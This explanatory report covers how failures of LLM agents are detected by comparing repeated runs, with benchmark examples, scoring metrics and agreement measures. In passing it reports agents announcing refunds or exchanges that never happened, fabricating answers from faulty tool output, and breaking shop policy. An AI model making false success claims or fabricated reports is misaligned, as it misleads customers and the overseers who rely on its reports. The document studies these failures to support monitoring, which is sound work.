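# Detecting failed LLM agent tasks from repeated runs

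## What counts as a failed agent task, and how is a failure detector scored?

A large language model (LLM) agent is a language model that works on a task in steps. At each step it either calls a tool, such as a database query or a web search, or writes a message to a user, then reads the response before choosing the next step. Companies use agents to handle customer requests, change software and look up information. Agents often fail, and the failures can be hard to see because an agent tends to end with the same fluent message whether or not it has completed the task. A failure detector is a rule that scores how likely a run is to have failed, without access to the correct result. One type of detector runs the agent several times on the same task and measures how much the runs agree, in the hope that correct runs tend to agree with each other more than failed runs do.

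### One task from start to finish

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, includes a complete example. A customer, played by a second language model, wants to exchange a desk lamp for a less bright one, preferably with an AC adapter. The agent runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o and has tools for looking up customers, orders and products and for changing orders. It searches for the customer by email address, gets an error, and then finds her by name and postcode. It opens her order, reads the list of lamps in stock, and offers her two, one with low brightness and one with the same medium brightness as the lamp she wants to exchange. The customer picks the medium one and confirms. The agent calls the exchange tool and, in its closing message, tells her that the exchange has gone through, with a refund of $2.70.

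One complete attempt like this is a run, and the record of its actions and observations is the trajectory. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) divides a run into turns. At turn *i*, the agent takes an action, either a tool call or a message, and receives an observation. When the run ends, a reward function assigns the whole trajectory 1 for success or 0 for failure. The lamp run gets 0 because τ-bench compares the final database with the one that the annotated correct exchange would produce, and the two differ in one item number.

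The simulated customer chose the lamp herself, and Yao and colleagues concede that she approved it without checking its features. They argue, however, that real customers do this too and that the agent has to cope with them.

### Silent failure

Nothing in the lamp trajectory shows that the task failed. The only error, a failed email search, was harmless, and the exchange tool returned a valid order record. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, call this a silent failure, meaning a run in which the agent misses the goal but produces no error or crash. They distinguish omissions, where the agent stops while the goal is still achievable, from harmful actions, where a step makes the goal unachievable. The lamp exchange is a harmful action because the shop allows only one exchange per delivered order.

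Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studies a narrower class, false success, in which the agent claims to have completed something but the database shows otherwise. In one example, an airline agent announces a $686 refund that is not recorded in the database. When an agent politely hands the customer to a human without finishing the task, Naagarajan and Streif count it as a silent failure, while Advani counts it as an honest one, so failure rates from the two papers do not measure the same thing.

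Silent failures can come from faulty tool output as well as from bad reasoning over a product list. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) describes experiments that injected faults such as truncated query results and locked databases into a realistic test environment. Agents fabricated answers when they accepted the faulty data on first contact, before any retry. In programming, the visible check can be too weak to catch a failure. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports 170 confirmed silent failures among 1,030 execution traces on security tasks, centred on code that passed its unit tests but was insecure.

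A benchmark can reveal such errors because someone wrote down the correct outcome beforehand. A shop that deploys an agent has no such record, because working out what the database should contain after each conversation is much of the work it needs the agent to do.

### Grading, detection and attribution

Grading means comparing a run with a known answer. Detection means estimating whether a run failed when no answer is available, and attribution means looking for the step that caused a known failure. Methods that compare repeated runs are detection methods. Researchers grade the runs only afterwards, to check whether the detector was right.

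Unlike detection, attribution requires finding the step that caused a failure, and such a step may not exist. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) define a decisive error as a mistake whose correction, with the later steps adjusted to match, would have turned the failure into a success. If there are several, they choose the earliest. Their best method found the right step in 14.2% of cases, and published accuracy on one part of their dataset has since reached about 52%. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failed customer-service runs to look for a step that made the goal unreachable, and found one in 66. Most of the other runs had stopped before reaching the goal. A detector can therefore be right that a run failed even when no single step caused the failure.

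### Why two runs of one task differ

Comparing runs only helps if they can differ. The best-known source of variation is sampling, in which a language model draws each next token (a word or part of a word) from a probability distribution. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero, the model always takes the most probable token.

Runs can still differ at temperature zero. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran every task five times, at temperature zero wherever the model allowed it, and agents still solved some tasks on one attempt and failed them on another. They point to rounding in floating-point arithmetic, where the order of operations slightly changes the result, and to server load, which changes how the hardware groups requests. A tiny numerical difference can change one token, which then affects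 the rest of the run.

Some tools also add variation. A live web search may return different results an hour later, but the database functions in τ-bench are deterministic, so the same call on the same data gives the same result.

Repeated runs of a task can differ because the simulated user behaves differently. Yao and colleagues set the agent to temperature zero and the simulated customer to temperature one, so much of the variation came from how the customer phrased things. Their GPT-4o agent solved about 61% of retail tasks on a single attempt, but the chance of solving the same task eight times out of eight was only about 25%. The simulated customer also makes mistakes, so two runs may disagree because it departed from its instructions. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the successor benchmark, measured a 40% error rate for the simulated user in the retail domain, with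 12% critical errors, compared with 16% and 6% in its new telecom domain. Bouchard and Chauhan held their simulated user at temperature zero to limit this variation, but they still caution that agreement across runs depends on both the agent and the user.

### The benchmarks and their answer keys

Seven benchmarks supply the graded runs on which researchers have tested detectors based on repeated runs or on single ones.

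- HotpotQA is a set of about 113,000 questions, built by Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *HotpotQA*, that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. The usual scoring compares the answer string with the key, by exact match or by partial overlap (F1), as in *Towards Interpretable and Reliable Reading Comprehension* (2021).
- BFCL-v4, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, tests tool calls. Bouchard and Chauhan use its 200 multi-turn tasks, where a run succeeds if its calls and final response satisfy the constraints written for that task.
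- τ²-bench covers retail, airline and telecom customer service. In telecom the simulated user has tools too, for instance to switch off airplane mode on a mock phone. Retail and airline tasks compare the final database with the correct one, and some also check what the agent told the customer. Telecom tasks test conditions on the final state, such as whether the phone has service.
- ALFWorld is a simulated household that the agent explores through text, with goals such as putting a clean mug on a desk. The simulator checks whether the goal condition holds.
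- AppWorld has 750 tasks across nine simulated everyday apps, including email and payments. *ProST* (2025) describes its grading: hand-written assertions about the final database, all of which must hold. According to *When Interfaces Speak* (2026), the tests also look for unintended changes, so paying the right friend and deleting a playlist along the way would count as failure.
- WebShop is a simulated online store in which the agent must buy a product that fits a description. The score depends on how well the purchase matches the requested type, attributes, options and price, and success usually means a full match.
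- SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real software issues from GitHub that human annotators screened. A run succeeds if the tests tied to the issue now pass and the tests that passed before still do.

Errors in these keys limit how well any detector can score. Rabanser and colleagues cite an audit that found mistakes in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in the original τ-bench, including wrong answers and ambiguous instructions. When they dropped those tasks, the agents' own confidence predicted success better, because an agent that solves a task and is confident about it looks overconfident if the key is wrong. A detector that correctly doesn't flag such a run is also marked wrong.

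The keys can also be too lenient. An agent that processes a return without asking the customer to confirm breaks τ-bench's policy but still gets full reward. Bouchard and Chauhan point out that the labels on 40 of the 114 tasks in τ²-bench's retail domain depend partly on another language model's reading of the conversation.

### Scoring a detector

Suppose a detector gives each of six graded runs a risk score between 0 and 1. The three failed runs score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and the three successful runs score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1.

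The most common summary is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success, so one can compute it by counting pairs. Three failures and three successes make nine pairs. The failure scored 0.9 outranks all three successes, the one scored 0.6 outranks two, and the one scored 0.2 outranks one, so the AUROC is 6/9, or 0.67. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1, while a value below 0.5 means the detector ranks successes as riskier than failures more often than the reverse. Ties normally count as half a pair, which matters here because agreement among three or four runs can take only a few values. Most studies compare runs from many different tasks (pooled AUROC), and only a few studies compare runs of the same task (within-task AUROC).

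An AUROC computed from few runs is imprecise. On τ²-bench's airline tasks, Bouchard and Chauhan had only 12 successful runs from GPT-4o mini. Their best detector there scored 0.647, with a 95% interval from 0.461 to 0.810, which includes the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

AUROC measures how well a detector ranks runs, but using the detector requires a threshold. If it flags every run that scores above 0.5, it flags the runs at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, two of which failed. Precision is the share of flagged runs that failed, here two thirds. Recall is the share of failed runs that the detector flags, also two thirds here. Lowering the threshold tends to raise recall and reduce precision. Advani trained a text classifier to find false successes. Flagging the riskiest 5% of runs caught 51% of the false successes at a precision of 72%, and flagging 20% caught 89% at a precision of 31%.

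A system can also withhold the results it flags, which is called selective prediction. Coverage is the share of tasks it still answers. In the six-run example, coverage falls to one half, and the share of answers that are wrong falls from one half to one third. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) reports a much better tradeoff for a guard that tests tool results for consistency. It checks, for example, that the number of records meeting a condition and the number not meeting it add up to the total. With faults in a quarter of cases, the system with the guard answered 67% of tasks and got 3.3% of those answers wrong, compared with about 24.6% wrong without the guard.

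### What happens when failures are rare

If we replace each successful run among the six with 100 copies of itself, there are 900 pairs of a failure and a success. The failure has the higher score in 600 of them, so AUROC is still 0.67. Recall is also unchanged. But the threshold of 0.5 now flags two failures and 100 successes, so precision drops from 67% to 2%. Precision changes because it depends on the ratio of failures to successes, which doesn't affect AUROC or recall.

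The table shows the same effect for a more useful detector, one that flags 60% of failures and 10% of successes, over 10,000 runs.

| Share of runs that fail | Failures flagged | Successes flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,000 of 5,000 | 500 of 5,000 | 0.86 |
| 20% | 1,200 of 2,000 | 800 of 8,000 | 0.60 |
| 5% | 300 of 500 | 950 of 9,500 | 0.24 |
| 1% | 60 of 100 | 990 of 9,900 | 0.06 |

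The lower two rows are close to the results Naagarajan and Streif report for their detector, which reads the agent's internal activations. When it flagged 10% of successful runs, its precision was 0.25 if 5% of runs failed and 0.06 if 1% failed.

Benchmark results mostly fall in the upper half of the table. Bouchard and Chauhan tested 20 combinations of model and dataset, and the failure rate ranged from 20% to 95%. A company would probably not deploy an agent that failed so often, so precision measured on a benchmark is likely to overstate precision in use, even if the AUROC stays the same.

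A detector with low precision can still save reviewers a lot of reading. If 5% of runs fail, a reviewer who opens runs at random reads about 20 to find one failure. A reviewer who opens only runs flagged by a detector with a precision of 0.25 reads about four. Because three of those four are false alarms, Naagarajan and Streif recommend using such a monitor to rank runs for human review, not to replace that review.

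## How is agreement among the results of repeated runs measured?

A detector measures agreement by determining which results count as the same and then computing a score from the matches. Researchers developed most of the methods for language models that answer questions directly, without tools, and later applied them to agents.

### Voting and entropy in single answers

The simplest method is to take a vote among the final answers. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, had a model write out its reasoning and answer each question 40 times. They ignored the reasoning and chose the most frequent final answer. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%. They suggest that several lines of reasoning usually lead to a hard problem's one correct answer,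 while mistaken lines of reasoning are less likely to lead to the same answer.

Failure detection relies on the same assumption, that mistakes differ from run to run. If they do, the model is probably wrong when its answers to a question disagree. SelfCheckGPT (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) applies this to longer text by sampling more responses to the same prompt and checking how well they support each sentence of the original response. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the methods that detect hallucinations from a model's consistency, without outside resources.

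Free text complicates the counting because the same answer can be worded in many ways. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning before measuring how spread out they are. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 if these count as three different answers, but 0.33 if the two versions of Paris count as one. The lower figure better reflects how little doubt there is.

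Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use semantic entropy to detect what they call confabulations, a subset of hallucinations in which the answers are both wrong and arbitrary. If a model gives the same false answer every time, the entropy is low and the method misses the error.

Agreement can detect errors in single answers well. Nan, He and colleagues (2025) report in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* that agreement had an AUROC of 0.891 on GSM8K for Llama3-8B, compared with 0.636 for the model's stated confidence. With GPT-4o, agreement reached 0.824. Results for agents are mostly lower, for example 0.62 to 0.78 for four agents on HotpotQA. The type of question probably explains some of that gap, since agreement reached only 0.745 and 0.693 for the same two models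 on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, even without tools.

### Three ways to count matches

Suppose an agent runs a task five times and returns the answers A, A, A, B and C.

The agreement share is the fraction of runs that give the most common answer, here 3/5, or 0.6. In general, if n(a) of k runs return answer a, the share is the largest value of n(a)/k. Mehta (2026) uses this share as the agreement score for agents in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*.

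Answer entropy takes all the answers into account. If p(a) is the fraction of runs that return a, the entropy is −Σ p(a) log p(a), summed over the different answers. It is 0 when all runs agree and grows as their answers spread out. Using base-2 logarithms, the entropy of the five runs is −(0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2), or about 1.37 bits. Kuhn and colleagues use natural logarithms, which make every value about 31% smaller, so a threshold from one study may not apply in another.

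Pairwise agreement is the fraction of pairs of runs whose results match. If five runs return A, A, A, B and C, three of the ten pairs match, so pairwise agreement is 0.3.

| Answers from five runs | Agreement share | Entropy (bits) | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, A, A, A | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| A, A, A, A, B | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.6 |
| A, A, A, B, B | 0.6 | 0.97 | 0.4 |
| A, A, A, B, C | 0.6 | 1.37 | 0.3 |
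| A, B, C, D, E | 0.2 | 2.32 | 0 |

The third and fourth rows have the same agreement share because the share ignores how the remaining runs split. Entropy and pairwise agreement do reflect the split, but one common alternative to A gives lower entropy and higher pairwise agreement than two less common ones, even though the common alternative is closer to overtaking A.

Pairwise agreement also works with partial matches. If a program scores the similarity of two results between 0 and 1, the agreement is the average score over all pairs, and the results don't have to be sorted into groups.

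All three measures give one score to the whole task. Bouchard and Chauhan instead score a single run by comparing it with others. They take a reference run at temperature zero and three extra runs at temperature 0.7, then measure the fraction of the extra runs that match the reference. In the example, a reference run that answered A matches two of the other four runs and scores 0.5, while one that answered B scores 0. Averaging this score with each of the five runs as the reference gives 0.3, the same as pairwise agreement.

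### Deciding whether two answers match

A program can compare short answers as text after normalising them, for instance by converting them to lower case and removing punctuation and articles. Wang and colleagues extracted the first number after the words "The answer is". This works when the answers come from a fixed set, but Wang and colleagues point out that open-ended text needs another test of whether two answers agree.

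String comparison easily fails on names. Mehta found agents that answered "Pasek and Paul" when the key had "Pasek & Paul", and "Kelly Osbourne" when it had "Kelly Lee Osbourne". Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 43.6% on HotpotQA under exact match but 81.5% when Mehta also accepted an answer that contained the correct one or was contained in it. These figures come from comparing answers with a key, but the same differences in wording can make two runs appear to disagree. Containment is too loose for sorting answers into groups, because "Paul" is contained in both "Pasek and Paul" and "Paul Simon".

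Kuhn and colleagues group answers with a natural language inference model, a classifier that estimates whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Two answers go in the same group only if each implies the other. "The lamp is in stock and costs $40" implies "The lamp costs $40", but the reverse is false, so they go in separate groups. The classifier reads each answer together with the question because "Paris" alone implies very little. Measured against the researchers' hand labels for 300 generations, the classifier's decisions were 92.7% accurate on one dataset and 95.5% on another. To save time, the program compares a new answer with only one member of each group.

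Longer answers vary much more in wording than in meaning. In *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026) ran 739 questions ten times each through a deployed agent that searches product documentation for answers. They kept the model, tools, documents and settings fixed, and compared all 45 pairs of answers to each question. BLEU, which measures how many words and phrases two texts share, averaged 0.49. BERTScore, which compares words using a language model's representation of their meaning, averaged 0.90. Gupta and colleagues conclude that exact matching and phrase overlap are unreliable signs of a change in the agent's behaviour.

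However, two answers can have a high BERTScore and still disagree. The researchers also had a judge model compare the two answers in each pair, and it classified 8,092 of the 33,255 pairs (about 24%) as not equivalent, even though the average BERTScore for every question was between 0.86 and 0.94. In 185 cases, two runs followed the same search process but made directly contradictory factual claims. More often, the runs had diverged during the search. The agent found the correct documentation page at least once in ten runs for 69.4% of questions, but in all ten runs for only 50.9%.

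Similarity also depends on the type of question. In *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026), a DeepSeek model answered the same 44 questions about one research paper eight times. The average similarity between runs was 0.921 for questions about facts, such as the publication reference, and 0.551 for questions that required a justification. A detector that used the same similarity threshold for both types would flag most of the justifications, whether or not they were wrong.

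Another option is to look only for conflict. Bouchard and Chauhan use the non-contradiction probability (NCP), which also relies on a natural language inference model. Let y be the closing message of the reference run, let y₁ to yₘ be the closing messages of the m extra runs, and let c(u, v) be the model's probability that texts u and v, read in that order, contradict each other. Then

NCP = 1 − (1/m) Σⱼ [c(y, yⱼ) + c(yⱼ, y)] / 2

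The formula averages both orders because the model may give different probabilities for them. If the averaged probabilities for three extra runs are 0.02, 0.10 and 0.90, NCP is 1 − 1.02/3, or 0.66. This test is more lenient than grouping by meaning, because results can differ without contradicting each other, as with "Your exchange is complete" and "You will receive a refund".

### When the result is a changed database

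Two runs can end with the same message but leave different databases. The agent in the lamp task, for example, would probably have closed with the same words if it had ordered the correct lamp. Runs that make the same change can also end with different messages, such as a long summary in one and a short confirmation in the other. According to Bouchard and Chauhan, the closing message is often only the agent's report of the actions that determine success.

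In a test environment, one can directly compare the databases that repeated runs produce. τ²-bench replays a run's tool calls in a fresh copy of the environment and grades the resulting database by its hash, a short code that identifies its exact contents. Comparing the hashes of two runs would show whether they ended in the same state, without an answer key. But any difference between the databases, however small, would count as disagreement, and the comparison would miss differences in what the agent told the customer.

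Bouchard and Chauhan's trajectory equivalence rate (TER) uses a judge model instead. The judge, Google's gemini-flash-lite, reads the transcripts of the reference run and one extra run and decides whether they reached the same outcome. With F for the reference run and F₁ to Fₘ for the extra runs,

TER = (1/m) Σⱼ 1[F ≡ Fⱼ]

where 1[F ≡ Fⱼ] is 1 if the judge considers the runs equivalent and 0 otherwise. With three extra runs, TER can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

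Under the judge's instructions, two runs are equivalent if they have the same net result, even if the agent asked different questions, called tools in a different order or repeated a failed call. If an agent makes a change and later reverses it, only the end state counts. When a task has several parts, every part must match. If neither run resolves the request, they are equivalent only if they end the same way, for instance with the customer transferred to a human. The judge is not shown the hidden task instructions or the grade, and is instructed not to assess whether either run is correct.

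To test the judge, Bouchard and Chauhan used the database checks from the retail and airline tasks. A pair counted as equivalent if both runs reached the correct database and as not equivalent if only one did. On 1,365 such pairs, 88% of the pairs the judge labelled equivalent were equivalent, and the judge identified 93% of the equivalent pairs. On the airline tasks, a larger model from the same family gave the same label as the judge on 91% of pairs.

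This test leaves out pairs in which both runs reached a wrong database, because the check does not show whether they made the same mistake. These are about 45% of the 2,460 pairs in the two domains (5 agents × 164 tasks × 3 extra runs). Failure detection depends heavily on such pairs, because if the judge wrongly treats two different failures as equivalent, TER is too high and the detector is more likely to miss a failure.

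### How many runs are enough?

With only a few runs, the agreement share is a rough estimate of how the agent would behave over many. Its true value is the probability of the agent's most likely answer. Mehta uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an observed frequency is likely to stray from the true probability, to argue that with probability at least 1 − δ the observed share lies within

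ε = √( ln(2/δ) / (2k) )

of the true share after k independent runs. For 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the margin is 0.78 with 3 runs, 0.43 with 10 and 0.30 with 20. Mehta calls the bound vacuous at 3 runs. Narrowing the margin to 0.1 would take 185.

The proof establishes only part of the bound. Hoeffding's inequality applies to an answer fixed in advance, and Mehta applies it to the answer that is truly most likely. The agreement share, however, is the share of the answer that came up most often in the runs, which may be a different one. Since this answer came up at least as often as the truly most likely one, the proof does show that the observed share is unlikely to fall far below the true share. It doesn't show that the observed share is unlikely to be far above it, and a detector needs that guarantee to avoid trusting an answer that only appears consistent. After a single run, for instance,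 the observed share is always 1, however uncertain the agent is.

If a task has only N possible answers, replacing 2/δ with 2N/δ repairs the bound by making it cover all N answers at once. With ten possible answers and 20 runs, the margin grows from 0.30 to 0.39. Free text has no fixed list of answers, so one can instead use some of the runs to pick the leading answer and the rest to measure how often it appears, so that the answer is fixed before the counting starts.

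The observed share is also too high on average. Suppose an agent gives each of two answers half the time, so the true share is 0.5. Three runs must split 3–0 or 2–1, so the observed share is either 1 or 0.67, and it averages 0.75.

| Runs | Average observed share when the true share is 0.5 | Chance that all runs agree | Margin from Mehta's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 25% | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 6% | 0.61 |
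| 10 | 0.62 | 0.2% | 0.43 |
| 20 | 0.59 | below 0.001% | 0.30 |

The share is overestimated because it uses the larger count, so a chance surplus of either answer raises it. An agent that always gives the same answer has a true share of 1 and no overestimate. With few runs, uncertain tasks therefore look more settled than they are, and shares based on different numbers of runs are not directly comparable. Entropy has a similar bias. It should be 1 bit for the agent with two equally likely answers, but three runs give 0.69 bits on average. For the same agent, pairwise agreement averages 0.5 with any number of runs, which is the true chance that two new runs match, but its value on a single task is still noisy.

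A detector can still be useful with few runs, because it has to rank many tasks and doesn't need a precise estimate for each one. Wang and colleagues got most of their improvement from 5 or 10 samples, and Kuhn and colleagues found that fewer than 20 were often enough. For agents, Bouchard and Chauhan found that the average AUROC of TER on τ²-bench rose from 0.63 with one extra run to 0.68 with three. Several of the scores they tested were still improving at three extra runs, so three may be too few.

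The main reason to stop early is cost, because each extra agent run repeats the whole task, whereas an extra sample from a single-answer model is only one more response. Mehta puts the cost of three runs of a HotpotQA question at $0.03 to $0.15, depending on the model. In Bouchard and Chauhan's experiments, the TER judge added only about $0.002 per task, so most of the cost came from the extra runs.

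### Keeping the runs independent

These calculations assume that no run influences another. Mehta made a separate call with a new random seed for each run, and the agent's tools only searched a fixed set of texts. In the DeepSeek experiment, each run began in a new context window, so the model couldn't see its earlier answers. If a system stored the first response and reused it, three runs would agree perfectly but provide no more evidence than one.

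Lin and colleagues warn that many older uncertainty methods assume independent data, which generally doesn't hold for agents that interact with an environment over many steps. Within a run, each step depends on the ones before it. Separate runs can still be independent if each starts afresh, but they can repeat the same mistake because they share the same model.

The runs also need enough randomness to differ. When Mehta first tested Gemini 3 Pro at temperature 0.7, more than 99% of runs had identical action sequences, which made the agent appear almost perfectly consistent. The service through which Mehta called the model did not fully apply the temperature setting unless the request also set top-p below 1. Top-p limits sampling to the most probable tokens, up to a chosen total probability. With top-p at 0.95, the agent produced an average of 3.2 different action sequences per question over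 ten runs.

Other settings can fail in the same way. *Scientific Agents* (2026) reports that a provider kept returning reasoning tokens after the researchers asked for minimal thinking. A simple precaution is to repeat a few tasks and check that the outputs vary.

Agreement scores are comparable only at the same temperature. In a small test by Mehta, with 20 questions and five runs each, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed one action sequence per question at temperature zero and an average of 1.7 different sequences at 0.7. Llama 3.1 70B's average rose from 2.3 to 3.3. Accuracy changed by no more than two percentage points for any of the four models tested. Comparing Claude's runs at temperature zero would therefore have revealed almost no differences, although its answers were no more accurate than at 0.7.

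Repeating the same prompt can also miss uncertainty about how to interpret the task. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) compares repeated answers to the same question with answers to equivalent rewordings. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, two answers from Qwen-3 8B differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2% of the time when it changed. Rewording increased disagreement in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test.

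Tools that change data create a more serious problem. If the first run of the lamp task exchanged the lamp and the second run used the same database, the shop's limit of one exchange per order would block the second exchange. The two runs would then disagree even if the agent had behaved identically. Each run therefore needs its own copy of the original database. A benchmark can easily provide these copies, but a company may not be able to copy every outside service its agent uses.

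Some actions are unsafe to repeat. Running a task four times could send four payments or four emails, and a real customer won't hold the same conversation four times. A company could let one run take real actions and confine the others to a test copy of its systems with a simulated customer, but the agreement scores would depend on how closely the copy and the simulation match reality.

Sampling actions without carrying them out avoids these side effects. Bouchard and Chauhan tried this with GPT-4o mini on the airline tasks. At each of 647 decision points in recorded runs, they sampled the agent's next action five times and checked how often the samples matched the action the agent had taken. The best score based on these matches had an AUROC of only 0.588, on just 50 tasks. The method cannot show what would have happened later in the run, such as whether the agent would have recovered from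 a bad step.

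## How well does answer agreement flag failures on question-answering tasks?

Mehta ran the most detailed test of whether repeated runs reveal an agent's wrong answers, using 200 questions from HotpotQA. Each question came with ten Wikipedia paragraphs, two with the necessary facts and eight distractors. The agent had three tools: one searched by keyword and returned titles, one retrieved the text under a title, and one submitted the final answer. Four models each attempted every question ten times at temperature 0.7, for a total of 8,000 runs.

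The tasks were short, with the average run taking four or five steps. Accuracy ranged from 72.2% for Gemini 3 Pro to 81.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agents still searched in different ways across runs. In ten runs of the same question, Claude used an average of 2.3 different action sequences and Llama 3.1 70B used 4.2. All four models were more accurate on questions where they used few different sequences.

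| Model | Accuracy with at most 2 sequences | Accuracy with 4 or more | Questions in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 41.2% | 122 and 66 |
| GPT-5 | 85.9% | 53.1% | 141 and 29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% | 60.3% | 155 and 32 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.3% | 64.7% | 61 and 104 |

This table is about actions, and an agent can reach the same answer by four different routes. Mehta's detectors use both actions and answers.

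### How many wrong answers the detectors catch

To test failure detection, Mehta tried to predict whether the most common of the ten answers was wrong. The table shows the rule that worked best for each model. The question counts are the whole numbers that fit the published percentages.

| Model | Rule for flagging a question | Questions flagged | Wrong answers caught | Precision | Recall | AUROC |
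|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | more than 4 action sequences | 43 | 31 of 57 | 72.1% | 54.4% | 0.775 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | answer entropy above 1.5 | 49 | 22 of 44 | 44.9% | 50.0% | 0.714 |
| GPT-5 | answer entropy above 1.5 | 62 | 22 of 39 | 35.5% | 56.4% | 0.688 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | answer entropy above 0.5 | 88 | 21 of 33 | 23.9% | 63.6% | 0.619 |

Claude's rule is only slightly useful. It flags 88 questions and catches 21 wrong answers, while flagging 88 questions at random would catch about 15. Gemini's rule flags 43 questions and catches 31 wrong answers, while flagging 43 at random would catch about 12.

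Answer agreement scored 0.62 to 0.71 on three models. The headline range extends to 0.78 because it includes Gemini's score, which comes from counting action sequences. The answer agreement scores are probably somewhat high, because Mehta reports the best of several measures for each model.

An independent test found similar values. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning*, Soudani, Zamani and Hasibi (2025) tested five search agents built on Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model. They scored each answer by the share of ten further runs that gave the same answer. The AUROC of this score was between 0.69 and 0.75 on 500 HotpotQA questions, and between 0.68 and 0.82 on two other question sets, PopQA and Musique.

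The agents in Soudani and colleagues' study were much weaker than Mehta's, with only 28% to 41% of HotpotQA answers correct. Part of that difference comes from scoring, because Soudani and colleagues required an exact match with the answer key. Some of the "failures" that agreement detected may therefore have been correct answers whose wording varied.

The same researchers got better results by disturbing the runs. Their method, R²C, returns to a step in a finished run and changes it, for instance by rewording the search query or prompting the agent to treat the documents found so far as unhelpful. The agent then continues from that step to a new answer. On HotpotQA this raised the AUROC to between 0.80 and 0.83. Averaged over all agents and question sets, three disturbed runs scored about 0.77, roughly as good as ten ordinary repeats. The disturbed runs probably did better because they explored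 more, retrieving about 25 different documents per question, compared with 15 for ordinary repeats.

### Comparison with the agent's own confidence

Asking the agent how confident it is takes much less compute than running it again. Mehta used one extra call after each run to ask for a confidence rating from 0 to 100. On 100 questions with five runs each, consistency across runs detected failures better than these ratings did for all three models tested.

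| Model | AUROC of consistency across runs | AUROC of stated confidence | AUROC of both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.651 | 0.522 | 0.646 |
| GPT-5 | 0.734 | 0.547 | 0.727 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.739 | 0.481 | 0.701 |

The sample is small. If about 20 of the 100 answers were wrong, the 95% margin of error on each AUROC is roughly ±0.14 by a standard approximation. Chance could explain Claude's gap, but it is less likely to explain Llama's gap of 0.26.

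The result also depends on how one measures confidence. An alternative to a confidence score stated by the model is P(true), the probability that the model assigns to the word "true" or "yes" when asked whether its answer is correct. *Bayesian Uncertainty Propagation for Agentic RAG Pipelines* (Donaldson, Walker and colleagues, 2026) tested P(true) on 200 HotpotQA questions. The AUROC was 0.70 with GPT-3.5-Turbo and 0.71 with GPT-4.1-Nano, close to what answer agreement achieves.

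In Soudani and colleagues' direct comparison, P(true) scored between 0.73 and 0.78 on HotpotQA and beat answer agreement for four of the five agents. However, they list P(true) among the methods that use the ten sampled answers, so some of its advantage may come from the repeated runs. It also requires token probabilities, which they could not get for GPT-4o-mini. Mehta's result therefore shows that confidence stated as a number is a poor signal for these models, but it does not show that self-assessment in general is worse than agreement.

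Token probabilities are much less useful when taken from the answer text itself. Predictive entropy, a standard measure of this kind, averaged an AUROC of 0.49 across Soudani and colleagues' tests, no better than guessing. Kook, So and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Beyond Confidence* that this is because a search agent copies many words from the documents it retrieves, and the model assigns copied words a high probability whether or not the document is relevant. In their runs of one research agent, the median run copied 93% of its content tokens. The agent's average confidence on questions that every run got wrong was still 87% of the peak value.

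### Voting and withholding answers

A system that has several answers to a question can return the most common one or answer only when the runs agree. Mehta compared these approaches with three runs per question.

| Model | Accuracy of one run | Accuracy of a vote | Accuracy when all three agree | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
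| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

Voting adds between 0 and 2 points. Withholding answers when runs disagree adds between 6 and 14 points for three models, and almost nothing for Gemini. Mehta attributes the difference to systematic errors by the agent. If it searches for the wrong person early on, the rest of the run follows from that mistake, and if most runs make the same mistake, the vote returns the wrong answer. Withholding needs only some disagreement, not a correct majority, so it fails only when the runs all give the same wrong answer.

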